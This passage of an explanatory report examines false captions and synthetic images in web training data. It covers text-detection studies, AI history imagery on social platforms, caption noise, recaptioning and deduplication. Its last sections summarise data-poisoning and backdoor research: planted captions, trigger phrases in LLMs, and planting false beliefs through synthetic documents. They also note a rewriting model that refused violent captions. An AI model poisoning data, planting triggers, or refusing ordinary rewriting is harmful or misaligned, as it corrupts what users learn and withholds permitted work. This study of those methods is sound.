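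The two studies that disagree most used the same archive and the same detector a month apart. For English pages, Bestvater and colleagues report 10%, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%. Correcting for detector error closes only a little of the gap. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, roughly Open Pangram's rate on the older pages in the Pew samples, and a sensitivity of 72%, the correction raises the 10% figure to 12.7%. For correction alone to raise it to 32.8%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages.

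The exclusion of short pages may explain more. If 42% of the Pew sample had too little text to qualify, and none of those pages contained AI writing, the share among the rest would be about 22%. Even with these generous assumptions, a large gap remains. The other likely causes are differences in the score at which each team counted a page as AI and in how it extracted the text. Pew's team chose its cut-off to match a commercial detector and flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, whereas the other team's settings flagged 4.5% of older English pages. Settings that flag more human text usually flag more AI text too. No one has published a full explanation of the gap, so the level for English pages is uncertain by a factor of about three. In both studies, the share is rising and .com pages have far more AI text than .edu or .gov pages.

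None of these figures measures falsehood. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether months with more AI text also had more factually incorrect statements and found no statistically significant link. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a modest effect, but their result is a good reason not to assume that machine-written text is wrong.

### From text to pictures

The text studies do not show that a quarter of the web's pictures are synthetic. A chatbot-written article about the Second World War may use a genuine archive photograph, and a blog post written by a person may use a generated image. The studies could not detect either case. The Pew Research Center team, for instance, worked from files that contain only a page's text.

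The same detectors also cannot measure how many captions are machine-written, because Open Pangram needs at least 50 words and alt text is usually much shorter. An image-text pair can therefore have a synthetic picture and a synthetic caption without affecting any of the percentages above. Dolezal and colleagues say that web-wide counts of other media are urgently needed. They also expect generated pictures to do a different kind of damage from generated text, since people have long treated photographs as evidence.

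The existing picture counts come from social platforms. For the AI Forensics report *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags in June 2025, using new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland. The hashtags concerned Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the pope, health and history. Two people independently examined the top 30 results of each search, without seeing labels or hashtags that might have influenced them. They worked by eye because they considered no automatic tool reliable enough for compressed, blurry footage that often mixes real and generated material. After some practice, they disagreed on about 4% of items, which they then discussed.

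About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery (183 of 720 in the first round and 161 of 690 in the second, ten days later). For "history" and its translations, the share ranged from 18% to 40% depending on the country and the date. AI imagery was much rarer on Instagram, though the report's Instagram figures are inconsistent. Its text gives 4.9%, while its counts for the three countries come to less than 3%.

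Many of these videos, such as those showing Trump as a toddler, would fool nobody. The history results were more troublesome. They included photorealistic scenes of historical people and events, which Stanusch and colleagues call "impossible photography". Some illustrated real events, as the invented picture of the dam at Karsa did. Others showed life in some past time and place from a first-person view.

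In the first round, 58% of the AI videos on TikTok had neither an official label nor a notice from their creator, and in the second round 41% had neither. Creators had applied all but one of the official labels. Only 17% of videos that mixed AI imagery with ordinary footage had a label, compared with 53% of fully synthetic ones, although mixed videos are probably harder for viewers to recognise. A notice can also be lost when a video is reposted. A YouTube creator disclosed that a clip of a huge explosion was AI-generated, but someone later reposted it on TikTok as real footage from Iran.

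These percentages describe what a new user saw near the top of certain searches during two days in June 2025. Other hashtags could give very different results, so the percentages do not describe TikTok as a whole. The study counted a video each time it appeared, and about 31% of the TikTok results were duplicates. Counting repeats makes sense for measuring exposure, because a video that turns up in three searches has three chances of being watched, but it does not show how many different fakes exist.

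### A hundred invented concentration camp scenes

Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, published by the memorial at the former Neuengamme concentration camp in Hamburg, examines 50 AI-generated images and 50 AI-generated videos of concentration camps that appeared on Facebook between 1 June and 7 August 2026. Possin first gathered every recent post he could find about Neuengamme, then added posts that Facebook's algorithm suggested and posts from general searches. He limited the number from very active accounts so that their posts would not make up most of the sample.

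Facebook had labelled 26 of the 50 images and 8 of the 50 videos as AI-generated, or 34 of the 100 posts. Some account owners added their own notice, but 56 posts had no label from either the platform or the account. About 40 had no warning of any kind, even when Possin counted comments in which other users pointed out the AI. Only one of the 50 images had an AI company's visible watermark.

Roughly half of the AI videos on TikTok had a label, but that figure includes notices from creators and Facebook's 34% does not, so the two are not directly comparable. With creator notices included, 44% of the Facebook posts had a label, close to the 42% and 59% that Stanusch and colleagues found in their two rounds.

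Possin's sample shows that platform labels are a poor filter. Anyone relying on them to clean this collection would have kept two thirds of the fakes. The sample cannot show what proportion of Holocaust pictures on Facebook are synthetic, since he chose only AI fakes. It also cannot show how Facebook treats fakes in general, because he did not draw the posts at random and could include only fakes he recognised.

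Of the 100 posts in the report, 81 show prisoners in striped clothing, 69 show barbed wire or fences, and 45 show deep mud. Only 11 show dead or badly injured prisoners. The most common theme, at 33%, is prisoners helping or comforting one another, and 28% show grateful prisoners with their liberators. Sixty-one posts are in black and white, and nine imitate worn archive prints, with grain and frayed edges. *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (2026), a summary by Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte, the foundation that runs the memorial, concludes that the posts mostly romanticise the Holocaust and notes that they attach the names of real places to invented scenes.

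That combination is worse for training data than random error, because unrelated mistakes might partly cancel out, while these pictures repeat the same hopeful story under the names of real camps. Individual posts had little reach, with a median of 115 likes, and Possin puts more weight on the number of posts. Crawlers do not select images by likes, so an unpopular fake can enter a dataset as easily as a popular one.

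Most of these posts probably do not enter web-scale datasets directly. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login, and Visokay and colleagues note that it misses many major social media platforms. The posts more likely enter when bloggers repost them, as with the Velm photograph. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

### What dataset audits have looked for

Researchers have repeatedly examined LAION's datasets and related ones, but mostly for other faults. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found pornography and racist stereotypes in an earlier LAION dataset. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and LAION withdrew the dataset and later released a cleaned version. *Who's in and who's out?* examined whose pictures the CLIP filter discards, and Taylor and colleagues studied a model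 that rates LAION's images for beauty.

These audits' priorities were reasonable, since abuse material harms real people whether or not any model learns from it. Pornography and abuse images are also easier to identify, because a reviewer can recognise pornography from the picture alone and investigators can compare files with databases of known abuse images. There is no comparable way to detect a false caption on a genuine news photograph.

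No published audit of a large image-text dataset appears to have measured the frequency of either misattributed pictures or undisclosed synthetic pictures of real events. Researchers know that such pictures exist, but not whether they make up one in a hundred pictures of historical events or one in ten thousand.

Surveys of fact-checks come closest to filling this gap. In *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) had human raters classify the pictures and other media in a large sample of fact-checks. Generated images became common in the sample only recently. When data collection ended in November 2023, most cases still involved simple methods, especially giving a genuine picture a false context. That supports the view that misattribution deserves at least as much attention as AI fakery, but the balance may have shifted since. Like Khatiwada's collection, the sample also reflects what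 fact-checkers choose to investigate, and they have little reason to check a wrong date on a hobbyist's page about a flood.

### How an audit could measure both faults

A useful audit would begin with an open dataset that includes recent pages. LAION-5B dates from 2022, before most generated pictures reached the web, so auditors could use it to measure how common misattribution was but would learn little about synthetic images today. MONET is newer but excludes stock-photo providers. Auditors would have to report this exclusion because it would affect the result.

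Most image-text pairs show products, recipes and other things with no place in the historical record. The auditors would therefore first select pairs whose text names an event, or a place together with a date, and then draw a random sample from them. They could use the tiers of Visokay and colleagues to include enough pages from archives, newspapers and small sites, and would then weight the results by each tier's true size. This selection would miss false pairs whose text is vague, so the result would apply only to captions that make a checkable claim.

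For each pair, two auditors would separately look for the earliest copy of the picture, the agency's caption and any independent evidence of the place and date. They would need a third verdict besides "true" and "false", because many old photographs have no traceable origin. If they dropped those cases, they would probably underestimate the error rate, since pictures without a known source are prone to wrong captions. They would also have to record dead links, because some publishers, like SalamPix's customers, remove pictures because they are false.

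Audits of synthetic pictures could be more automated. Auditors could run a detector on news photographs from before image generators existed and measure its false alarms, just as the text researchers did with old web pages. They could then apply the correction formula to newer pictures and check the flagged ones by hand. This method will not work for misattribution, because no period was free of false captions. The photograph title "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa", for example, was already wrong decades before the web existed.

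The audit would take considerable work but would be feasible. If 1% of the selected pairs had a false caption, a simple random sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 of them, and auditors could estimate the true rate at between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. If two checkers each spent half an hour on every picture, the audit would take 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. Auditors should report the result both for distinct pictures and for all pairs, because a false caption copied by 500 websites counts once in the first figure and 500 times in the second.

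## Experiments on noisy captions

Nobody has measured how often pictures have false captions, but researchers have done many experiments on how poor captions affect a model in training. Most used captions that have little to do with the picture, and the results are fairly reassuring, because a model can learn a lot from bad text if it has enough of it. The results are not reassuring about misattribution, for reasons that start with the loss function, the formula whose value a training program tries to minimize.

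### The loss function

Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, takes a batch of N image-text pairs at a time. For one picture in the batch, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + … + e^(s_N/τ)) ]

The term s₁ is the cosine similarity between the picture and its own text, and s₂ to s_N are the picture's similarities to the other texts in the batch. The temperature τ determines how much small differences in similarity matter. Exponentials are always positive, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1, and it serves as the probability the model assigns to the picture's own text. The negative logarithm is close to 0 when that probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The program also runs the calculation in the other direction, comparing each text with all the pictures, and averages the two results (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, *VeCLIP*,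 2023).

Suppose a batch has four pairs, τ is 0.05, and a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own text and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 to the other three texts. The model then gives the right text a probability of 66%, and the loss is 0.42. If training raises the first similarity to 0.40 and the others stay the same, the probability rises to 93% and the loss falls to 0.07.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so for the blogger's copy of the Velm photograph, s₁ is the similarity to the false caption. If the same batch includes a copy with a true caption, that caption counts as a wrong answer. This would be fairly uncommon. If CLIP's 400 million pairs included 1,000 copies of the photograph, a given copy would share its batch of 32,768 pairs with another copy about 8% of the time.

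Models that write text use a different loss, which *CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sets out. The model receives the picture and the beginning of the caption and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that comes next in the caption. After "Flood in", the next word in the blogger's caption is "Karsa", so the model learns to write "Karsa".

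### Learning from poor captions

In 2022 it was still unclear whether captions helped a vision model, because CLIP differed from its rivals in data, size and much else. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, a contrastive method that needs no text and matches each picture with an altered version of itself, such as a crop. The researchers trained both methods on the same pictures with the same type of image network, then tested how well the resulting models transferred to 12 recognition tasks involving subjects such as aircraft, flowers and pets.

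When trained on about 120,000 pictures from COCO, a collection with careful human captions, CLIP averaged 57.5% and SimCLR, which learns from pictures alone, averaged 56.0%. With 100,000 pictures and their titles from the photo site Flickr, CLIP averaged only 34.7%, against 55.5% for SimCLR. CLIP rose to 54.8% when a captioning model rewrote the titles, and to 58.8% with five such captions per picture. CLIP also overtook SimCLR when trained on 500,000 Flickr pictures with their original titles.

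Santurkar and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to how fully a caption describes what is visible. They estimate that one COCO pair is worth five from Flickr, where people rarely describe what viewers can already see. Descriptive captions are good for teaching a model to recognise objects such as surfboards. But COCO's annotators were told not to use proper names, so the best captions in the study could not have taught a model where or when anything happened. By the same standard, "A man carries a child through a flooded street" is a better caption than "Velm, 14 May 2016", even though only the second gives the place and date.

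Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) tested a harsher case in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*. They wanted to train an ordinary image classifier, which needs one label per picture from a fixed list, on pictures that had only captions. Their program searched each caption for the names of 100 kinds of object. In a set of about 135,000 pictures, searching the Flickr tags labelled some 20,000, and about 56% of those labels were correct. Only 8% of all the pictures got a correct label, and a classifier trained on labels like these learned nothing. A contrastive model trained on the raw captions of the same pictures identified the right object in about 20% of test images, compared with 1% for guessing.

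That is an impressive recovery from very poor text. But most of the captions in this set failed because they did not name the object, and only a small share named the wrong one. The result is therefore better evidence about irrelevant captions than about false ones.

The same researchers also compared two kinds of wrong label. They trained classifiers on another set of pictures, using human-checked labels, labels from a CLIP model, or labels from the caption search. About 90% of CLIP's labels and 89% of the search's labels were correct. The classifier trained on human-checked labels scored 80.1%, and the one trained on CLIP's labels scored 77.8%, but the one trained on the search's labels scored 71.4%, even after the researchers adjusted for the amount of data.

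Feuer and colleagues think the difference comes from the pattern of the errors. The search's mistakes were close to random, while CLIP's probably still contained useful information about the picture. This suggests that systematic errors don't always do more harm than random ones.

But a score for recognising objects doesn't measure knowledge of an event. The caption "Flood in Karsa" is a helpful error for object recognition because a model can still learn from it what a flood looks like. A model trained on many such captions could do very well on standard tests and still put the Velm photograph in the wrong town.

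### One photograph with 1,000 copies

Suppose the web contains 1,000 copies of the Velm photograph, and 300 of them have the caption "Flood in Velm, May 2016". The effect of the other 700 depends almost entirely on whether their captions agree with one another.

If all 700 have different, unrelated captions, such as file names and advertisements, the true caption is still by far the most common, at 30% of the total against 0.1% for each of the others. Few of the others name a place, so they offer few alternative answers when someone asks where the flood was.

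If all 700 name Karsa, a captioning model that fits the data gives Karsa a probability of 70%. This follows from the loss. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to Karsa, leaving 1 − p for Velm. The average loss on the place name is

−[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p is 0.7, where it comes to 0.61. A model that somehow knew the truth and gave Velm 90% would have a loss of 1.64, and training would push it back towards Karsa. The error can also grow in use. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer would say Karsa every time, not 70% of the time.

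The outcome therefore depends on the size of the largest group of copies that share an error. If the 700 false captions were split evenly among ten other floods, each would have 70 copies and Velm would still be the most common caption by far. Velm loses its lead only when a single false caption has more than 300 copies. Viral posts can produce that pattern by accident, and people who plant false captions can aim for it.

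Collecting more data helps only against unrelated captions. ALIGN, an early rival to CLIP, was trained on 1.8 billion noisy pairs, and according to Vo it did well because it had enough pairs to make up for the noise. But a crawl ten times larger, with 3,000 copies naming Velm and 7,000 naming Karsa, leaves the probability of Karsa at 70%.

Contrastive training is a little less like a majority vote. In theory, a contrastive model that fits the data perfectly scores a text by how much more often it accompanies a picture than chance would predict. Suppose the Karsa caption is three times as common as the Velm caption across the whole dataset, perhaps because it also accompanies genuine pictures of Karsa. Its 70% share is then divided by three, which gives about 23%, and the Velm caption scores higher with its 30%.

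All these figures are for a model whose only evidence is the captions. A real model's training data may also include other pictures of the same street or news reports about the Velm flood, and either could change the answer.

Deduplication changes the numbers, and the result depends on what a curator counts as a duplicate:

| Method | 700 unrelated captions | 700 captions naming Karsa |
|---|---|---|
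| No deduplication | Velm 30%, each other caption 0.1% | Velm 30%, Karsa 70% |
| Keep one copy of the picture, chosen at random | 30% chance that the Velm caption survives, otherwise an unrelated one | 30% chance that the Velm caption survives, 70% that the Karsa caption does |
| Remove repeated pairs of the same picture and text | Velm is one of 701 captions | Velm 50%, Karsa 50% |

Deduplication does harm when the wrong captions are unrelated, because it removes the repetition that made the true caption stand out. If only one copy survives, the photograph has a 70% chance of losing its connection to Velm altogether. When the wrong captions agree, deduplication helps somewhat by removing the advantage that Karsa gained from copying, but it still can't identify the true caption. A single surviving copy also affects the model less than 1,000 copies would, whichever caption it has.

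A curator could also keep the caption that fits the picture best. Lai and colleagues tried this on pictures with several alt texts, using CLIP's similarity score, and compared it with choosing one at random. With 12 million pictures, random choice did slightly better on most tests, including ImageNet (31.6% against 31.1%). For the Velm photograph, picking the highest score would rule out the advertisements but give the curator little basis for choosing between two towns.

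Deduplication is now routine, though companies describe it only briefly. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI reports removing duplicates from about 10 million training examples by comparing pictures and texts together. It combined this with filtering, a new mixture of sources, and synthetic data, and raised a small model's average score on 20 public tests by 11.7 percentage points. The published results don't separate the effect of deduplication from that of the other changes. The tests cover skills such as counting and reading charts and documents, so a model could lose the right caption for thousands of news photographs without any effect on its score.

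### What similarity filters catch

The CLIP filter used to produce LAION-5B deletes image-text pairs with low similarity scores. It works very well on captions that belong to a completely different picture. In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) gave CLIP captions from four news organisations, each with the right photograph and four random ones. CLIP picked the right photograph 97.39% of the time.

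People who misuse a photograph rarely choose one at random, so Luo and colleagues built a harder test. They matched genuine captions with genuine, plausible-looking photographs from other events. Some showed the right kind of scene, and others showed the right person on a different occasion. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, their software found a picture of flooding in New York and another of a highway wrecked by an earthquake in Chile. They selected the pairs so that in half of the cases CLIP scored the false photograph at least as high as the true one.

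CLIP therefore does no better than chance at choosing between the two photographs. This result follows from the test's design and doesn't measure how CLIP performs on the web as a whole. The test does show a limit of any filter with a fixed threshold, which in such cases can't admit the true pair without also admitting the false one. The researchers were studying detection, but the same reasoning applies to cleaning training data, because "Flood in Karsa" fits the Velm photograph about as well as "Flood in Velm" does.

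Training a model for the task helped only modestly. A version of CLIP that learned from all the false pairs judged 66% of a mixed test set correctly and caught 56% of the false pairs. People did no better. Five workers looked at each of 200 pairs without a search engine, and on average they accepted 96% of the true pairs but caught only 35% of the false ones. For 31 of the 100 false pairs, all five workers missed the error.

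The workers were less accurate when they thought a search would help, and later systems do search. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025), which describes NewsCLIPpings as the largest test of its kind, gives its models other captions found by searching for the same image. These would probably expose a photograph that one blogger has misused. But if most of the pages found name Karsa, the extra captions could make the error more convincing.

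A similarity filter can also discard true information. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of text that such a filter deletes when it keeps only the best-matching 30% of image-text pairs. One is "Image Not Found", which is useless as a caption. Another is "Italien - Ligurien", German for "Italy - Liguria", which gives the picture's supposed location but doesn't describe what it shows. For a picture of a flood, a false caption that mentions a flood would probably outscore a true one that contains only a town and a date.

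Checking each object separately doesn't solve the problem either. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning*, studied generated pictures that fit their texts overall but lack some of the things mentioned. They found that searching for a better overall match did not reliably correct this. Their system looks for each named thing in the picture and rewrites the caption around those it finds. When they added each method to the same captioning systems, theirs produced better captions than matching by overall similarity. In the Velm photograph, an object detector could confirm the man, the child and the water but neither town, so a rewrite on this principle would tend to remove both towns' names.

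### Replacing the captions

Filtering discards good pictures that have bad captions. Recaptioning keeps those pictures, and researchers have tried several ways of combining the new captions with the old.

Nguyen and colleagues started with 128 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl. They kept the original text for the 30% of pictures whose text matched best, and used a captioning model, BLIP2, to write captions for the rest. A CLIP model trained on these pairs after a further similarity check beat the best method that used only original text by 2 percentage points on ImageNet and by 4 on average across 38 tasks. It was also about twice as good at retrieval (finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption).

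The benefit shrank as the pool grew. On ImageNet, the advantage over the best filter fell from 2.5 points with 400 million pairs to 1.2 points with 1.28 billion. The researchers suggest that a lack of variety in the synthetic captions is partly responsible. A typical BLIP2 caption has more words than a web caption and more of them describe visible things, but BLIP2 captions as a group contain fewer distinct phrases.

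Lai and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, tried to keep the original information in the new text. A vision-language model first described each picture in fewer than 20 words without seeing the alt text. A language model then merged the description with the alt text into one sentence. Using 12 million pictures, the researchers compared three kinds of training text:

| Training text | Right caption ranked first (COCO) | ImageNet accuracy |
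|---|---|---|
| Alt text only | 22.6% | 31.1% |
| Merged captions only | 46.8% | 21.0% |
| Alternating between the two | 46.0% | 37.5% |

The merged captions doubled the retrieval score but made the model considerably worse at classification. Alternating between the merged and original captions gave most of the benefits of both, which suggests that the rewriting removed something useful from the messy originals. When Feuer and colleagues blanked out every word in their captions except the object names and the words of the test prompt, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, so the model had been learning from the surrounding words too.

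Yu and colleagues also merged web text with model-written captions, but to train models that generate text. They trained models on the same 100 million pictures with different captions and scored the models' descriptions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. On COCO, web text gave a score of 85.5, model-written captions 96.9 and merged captions 115.7. On SEED-Bench, a broader test of visual understanding, model-written captions gave the lowest score, 43.2%, compared with 48.7% for web text and 49.8% for merged captions.

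Simply mixing web text with model-written captions had worked for CLIP but gave no consistent gain here. Perhaps a model that writes text tends to imitate the style of its training captions, while CLIP only has to match captions to images.

### What happens to names, dates and places

Yu and colleagues trace the problem with recaptioning to the data that captioning models learn from. Conceptual Captions, a popular collection, took alt text from the web and replaced specific names with general terms to make captioning easier to learn. A caption about Justin Timberlake performing at a festival in Franklin, Tennessee, on 23 September 2017 became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". Vo reproduces another original caption that went through this process, for a news photograph of a worker clearing debris in Balakot, Pakistan, in November 2005. Without the place and date, a reader could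 not tell which disaster the photograph shows.

A model that learns to write captions from such examples does the same. Yu and colleagues showed pictures to models trained on web text, model-written captions or merged captions. The models trained on web text or merged captions could identify a celebrity and the location of an event, while the one trained on model-written captions gave only general descriptions. The researchers call this "World Knowledge Loss". Their handful of examples convincingly demonstrates the loss but doesn't measure how much knowledge is lost.

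Lai and colleagues do give numbers for a less direct test, which measured whether their models could find other pictures of the same person in a set of faces. The model trained on alternating captions did better than ordinary CLIP with 3 million or 12 million training pictures, but clearly worse with 200 million, scoring 48.5 against 56.5. At 200 million it still did better than CLIP on average across the six kinds of picture in the test, and the two were almost equal on landmarks.

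One plausible explanation is that names in alt text help a model tell faces apart, and the alternating method uses the alt text only half the time. The researchers did not test this, and matching faces differs from knowing about an event. But the decline occurred at the larger scales, which are closer to those of real systems.

Some of the losses would affect historical captions most. When the alt text described something illegal or violent, the language model in the *VeCLIP* system sometimes refused to rewrite it, and the system then used only the description of the picture. Captions about massacres and wars seem especially likely to trigger refusals. The system also cut off long alt texts, which could remove the place and date that news captions often put at the end. Training on the original alt text half the time, rather than only on the new captions, would limit the damage.

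Like the Qwen team's rewriting model, merging preserves false names along with true ones. Yu and colleagues told their language model to keep the web caption's details and that the model-written caption might contain errors. With the blogger's alt text, the result would be something like "A man carries a child through a flooded street in Karsa in June 2023". This caption would describe the picture better than the blogger's did, so it would probably get a higher similarity score and be even harder to filter out.

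More recent work has made captions more accurate about what is visible. In *RICO*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that strong models still made plain mistakes, such as miscounting buses. Their system generates an image from a caption, compares it with the original and corrects the caption where the two differ. Two rounds raised one model's caption accuracy from 42% to 59% on a test of detail.

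The instructions also mention world knowledge, but the comparison is visual. An image generator would probably draw much the same flooded street for Velm as for Karsa, so the comparison would not show that the name needs correcting.

Developers also use different captions at different stages. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, a study from November 2026, the visual encoder normally learns from the original alt text, while later training on pictures and language together uses captions from a Qwen model. An encoder could therefore learn to associate a picture with a place name that is never paired with that picture in the language model's training.

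None of these experiments measured what a model knows about real events after training on each kind of caption, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. Whether specific or generic captions are better depends on how many of the names are true. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Naming the event is then worthwhile only if the name is right more than c/(1 + c) of the time. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the threshold is 50%, and if it loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%. Ordinary captions from news agencies should easily exceed both thresholds. The Velm photograph falls below both because 700 of its 1,000 copies wrongly name Karsa, so a generic caption that names no town would be better.

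A curator could therefore keep the names where copies of a photograph agree and remove or check them where copies conflict. The curator would have to compare the captions before deduplication, which can delete the only sign of a conflict. The method would still miss an error that nearly every copy shares, like the wrong city in the title of the Berdychiv photograph.

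## Experiments that plant false captions and false facts

Research on data poisoning can show the effect of a false caption on one particular photograph, which tests of ordinary caption noise miss because they usually score a model on thousands of pictures at once. Security researchers add false examples to a private copy of some training data, train a model on it, and check for the error they planted. Other researchers plant false facts in text and test how firmly a model holds them.

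### Three false pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP-type models on collections of 3 million and 15 million captioned pictures. They chose a random picture and a random wrong label from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then added false pairs that connected the two. With three false pairs among 3 million, the model gave the picture the wrong label 40% of the time. With 15 among 15 million, it did so 20% of the time. Random guessing would produce the chosen label about 0.1% of the time. The models did not become significantly less accurate on other pictures, so a standard test would not have revealed the error.

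Each rate is a share of only 32 trained models, so the true rate behind the 40% could be anywhere from about 26% to 58%. Even 26% is high for three pairs. Repetition partly explains it, since each model was trained on the data 30 times over. The lack of competing true captions probably matters more. The target picture came from a set that the researchers had kept out of training, so the training data presumably contained no true caption for it. The equivalent on the web would be a flood photograph that survives only on the blogger's page and two copies of it. Carlini and Terzis did not test a picture that also had 300 true captions.

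In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked at a larger scale, using LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B. They altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, and changed the model's label for a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. This figure is rough because it comes from one model and ten target labels. In a second test, altering the same number of images made a safety filter wrongly classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Such an error could remove a genuine war photograph from a later dataset.

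Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) achieved the highest success rates. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, they planted 35 false captions for each of 24 pictures. They trained one model on a million picture-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions and another on a million from YFCC, a noisier collection of Flickr pictures.

| Study | Pairs in training | Planted pairs | Share of data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
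| Carlini and Terzis | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues | About 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |
| Yao and colleagues, Conceptual Captions | 1 million | 35 per picture | 0.0035% per picture | 96% (23 of 24) |
| Yao and colleagues, YFCC | 1 million | 35 per picture | 0.0035% per picture | 92% (22 of 24) |

Noise may offer some protection, because a model that has trouble learning true associations should also have trouble learning false ones. Yao and colleagues found some support for this when they taught models to respond to a trigger, a particular word or sentence in a search query. They needed 50 to 75 planted examples in the cleaner collection to bring the target pictures into the top five and top ten results more than 80% of the time. In the noisier collection, they needed 75 for a trigger word and 250 for a trigger sentence.

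But in the tests on single pictures, which are closer to misattribution, success levelled off at 35 captions on both collections. An older method used for comparison did slightly better on the noisy data, with 16 pictures out of 24 against 15. Whatever protection noise gives also comes with lower accuracy. Without any planted captions, the model trained on YFCC classified 11% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 33% for the other model, though part of that gap arises because the test pictures came from Conceptual Captions.

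Later training on clean data helped only a little. After ten passes through 100,000 clean pairs, the model trained on Conceptual Captions still gave the planted answer for 18 of the 24 pictures. The clean pairs probably contained nothing about those pictures, so this was a weaker remedy than adding the correct caption.

### Chosen errors and accidental ones

Carlini and colleagues point out that large models cope well with random noise, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen error can change a particular answer. The blogger whose caption placed the Velm photograph in Karsa made an honest mistake, and it is an open question whether that caption is more like random noise or chosen error.

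Planted captions are powerful mainly because they are consistent with one another. If 700 websites copy the blogger's caption, those copies are consistent too, so they resemble a planted set more than ordinary noise.

Researchers have an advantage over bloggers because they can select texts for their effect. *ToxicTextCLIP* compares an older method with a refined one that selects texts more carefully. On Conceptual Captions, the refined method misled the model about 23 of 24 pictures, but even the older method misled it about 15. Captions that nobody selected might mislead a model less often than either.

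The kind of error also matters. All three studies planted wrong object labels, such as "basketball" for a dog, which the image itself contradicts. Nothing in the Velm photograph contradicts "Karsa", so a model might learn the false town more easily. But the name Karsa may appear in only a few of the model's training captions, while basketballs appear in thousands, and that could make the false town harder to learn. None of the studies planted a false place or date. Two of them used Conceptual Captions, which would have been a poor choice for such a test because it has few specific names left.

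Pictures and captions in a dataset also become mismatched without anyone writing a false caption, because the picture at a web address can change while the stored caption stays the same. If a newspaper reuses the address of its lead photograph, the caption "Flooded street in Velm" may end up beside a picture of another flood. Carlini and colleagues found that 183 million of about 408 million pictures had changed between the dataset's release in November 2021 and August 2022.

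That count uses a very strict standard, including any picture whose old and new versions have a CLIP similarity below 0.99. Resizing or recompressing a picture might be enough to lower the similarity that far, so most of the changes may be harmless. The researchers do not report how many captions became false. They examined a few thousand of the websites, including the 700 with the most changes, and found no sign of malice. There is therefore good evidence that pictures stop matching their captions by accident, but this dataset provides no evidence that anyone has exploited the weakness on purpose.

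### 250 documents and a trigger

The largest study of how many planted documents it takes to change a language model's behaviour is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, which included more than 20 times as much clean text.

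This is compatible with the calculation for the Velm photograph, even though the outcome there depended on the share of copies naming each town. The trigger phrase presumably occurred nowhere in the clean text, so more clean text never taught the model a different response to it. Similarly, another 100 million pictures of cats and kitchens would not change which town the model associates with the Velm photograph. Clean data dilutes a falsehood only if it concerns the same subject, as would another copy of the photograph with its true caption or a news report on the flood.

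The 250 documents taught the models an automatic response rather than anything false about the world. This result does not show that 250 web pages could change what a model learns about a well-documented event, because a false account would have to compete with true ones. A learned behaviour can fade even when nothing in the training data contradicts it. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues taught an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The effect gradually weakened, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed the planted examples into the data.

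### How deeply a planted fact goes

Researchers use synthetic document finetuning to plant a false belief in a model. They take a finished model and train it further on AI-written documents that treat a false claim as true. They usually do this for safety research, for example to test a model that wrongly believes nobody is evaluating it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, generally one at a time. For each fact they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Some of the facts were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Others were believable, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. The false caption on the Velm photograph is also believable, because basic geography doesn't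 rule out a flood in Karsa.

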